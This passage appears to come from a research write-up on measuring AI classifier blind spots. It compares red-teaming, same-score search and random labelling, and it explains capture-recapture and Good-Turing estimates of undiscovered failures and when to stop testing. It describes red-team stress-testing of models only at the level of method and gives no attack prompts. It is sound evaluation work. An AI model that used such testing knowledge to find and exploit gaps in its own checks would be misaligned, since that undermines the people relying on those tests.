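3. Give a red team and a same-score team the same budget for each version, for example 100 working hours, 200,000 queries and 1,000 human labels. Give both the same access to the model's weights. A third team, with the same budget, labels randomly chosen prompts.
4. Mix the three teams' prompts together and have people label them without seeing the scores or knowing which team sent them.
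5. Have each team describe the blind spots it believes it has found. Independent testers then write new prompts with and without the suspected feature, and people label those too.
6. Count the confirmed blind spots at several points in the budget, and rate their severity, realism and novelty.

The third team is necessary because labelling more text can reveal errors on its own, as Kezins and colleagues found. If neither specialised method does better than random labelling, the extra effort has no benefit.

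Several versions are necessary because 12 blind spots are too few. Suppose one method finds 60% of the planted blind spots and the other finds 40%. With 12 blind spots, this 20-point difference has a standard error of about 20 points, so it could easily be chance. With 60, the standard error falls to about 9 points.

Planted blind spots may not resemble natural ones. Training on reversed labels could produce unusually confident errors, which would help a team that searches the extremes of the scale. Researchers can also plant only the failures they can imagine. They should therefore report natural blind spots separately, even though nobody knows how many there are.

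### Estimating what both methods missed

The overlap between two searches can help estimate an unknown total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later take a second sample. The share of tagged animals in that sample indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

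Suppose red-teaming finds 40 blind spots in a classifier and same-score search finds 30, of which 12 are in both sets. Red-teaming found 12 of the 30, or 40%, so it probably found about 40% of all the blind spots. If 40 is 40% of the total, the total is 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ found by each method and m by both,

N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two methods together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves 42 unseen.

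*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version called Chapman's formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which works better for small numbers. Here it gives 97. The estimate is still imprecise because the overlap is only 12. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 65 to 129, so the number unseen could be from 7 to 71.

The interval is valid only if the two searches are independent and every blind spot is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold, and the table shows how much the estimate can change when they fail.

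| Situation | True total | Red-teaming | Same-score search | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 100 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Both methods favour the same easy blind spots | 150 | 40 | 40 | 19 | 84 |
| Each method favours different blind spots | 100 | 35 | 35 | 6 | 204 |

In the second row, each method finds 60% of 50 easy blind spots and 10% of 100 hard ones. The easy ones create a large overlap, which makes the search look more complete than it is. In the third row, red-teaming finds 60% of one half of the blind spots and 10% of the other, while same-score search finds 10% of the first half and 60% of the second. The overlap is small because the methods look in different places, and this makes the formula overestimate how many blind spots remain.

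The second bias is a particular danger here because testers use both methods in order to find different things. The sampled and human-found errors in *Beat the Machine* were so different that an estimate based on their overlap would probably be far too high. But both methods may also find the largest blind spots first, which would push the estimate down. A tester cannot tell from the three counts which effect is stronger. The estimate also leaves out any blind spots that neither method could ever find, since they don't affect the counts.

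Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate an AI agent's total number of actions from several incomplete logs, then compared the estimates with the known total. In a live test in which parts of the logging system repeatedly failed, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. Counting all of those as failures lowers the figure to 90%.

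The results were much worse in simulations that broke the assumptions. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that one of the records could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so nothing in the output revealed the problem. Theodoro concludes that users have to check the assumptions against the system's design because they cannot confirm them from the estimate.

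Matching records also caused errors. In one setting, the interval contained the true number in 95% of simulations when exact identifiers linked the records, but in only 40% when Theodoro matched actions by what they did. Blind spots have no identifiers, so if one team reports "requests in financial jargon" and another "requests to mislead investors", someone has to decide whether these are the same. In the example with 40 and 30 blind spots, counting 16 matches instead of 12 gives an estimated total of 75, and counting 8 gives 150.

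With lists from three searches, a statistical model can account for some pairs of methods that tend to find the same things, although it still needs an assumption about all three together. In the proposed experiment, the team that labels random prompts would supply the third list. The researchers could also check the model by using the three lists to estimate the number of planted blind spots and comparing the estimate with the actual number, 60.

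### Deciding when to stop

To decide whether to stop testing, an owner needs to know only how likely the next prompt is to reveal a new kind of error, not the total number of blind spots. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this likelihood for software testing with a method from ecology, treating each test input as an animal and each kind of behaviour as a species.

The method uses the rarest species found so far as a guide to those still missing. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw shows a new species is

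U = f₁ / n

Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and find nine kinds of error, four of which appear only once. The chance that the next prompt shows a new kind of error is about 4 / 1,000, or 0.4%. If every kind had appeared many times, the estimate would be zero.

The calculation assumes random sampling, which a red team that follows up its successes doesn't do. Böhme examined a similar problem with AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer. Over a combined 8.2 months of testing on six programs, the bias in the estimates shrank as the number of tests grew. That is encouraging for long automated searches, but a human search of 1,000 prompts is much shorter. A red team's estimate also describes what the same team would find next rather than what users would find.

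*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a stricter version that gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid even if the tester checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. The tester needs a rule for deciding whether a failure is new, but doesn't have to list every kind in advance.

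The researchers tried the method on records of AI agents writing software, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a model judge did most of the labelling and the researchers corrected for its errors, they needed only 896 reference labels but had to run 8,943 sessions. A limit of 10% is loose for a classifier that handles millions of prompts, and a stricter limit would require more tests.

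Like OmniInput, the method can weight its results to correct for a test set that differs from ordinary use, if the tester knows how much it differs. A tester can work out these weights by sampling real prompts evenly across score bands. Red-teaming doesn't allow this, because nobody knows how likely users are to send the prompts a red team writes. A same-score search that picks prompts for their variety has the same problem, because the probability of choosing each prompt is also unknown.

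Even a valid limit applies only to the prompts that users are expected to send. An attacker may send thousands of prompts chosen to be different from those, and may start with a kind that causes a failure ordinary users would see only once in a million prompts.
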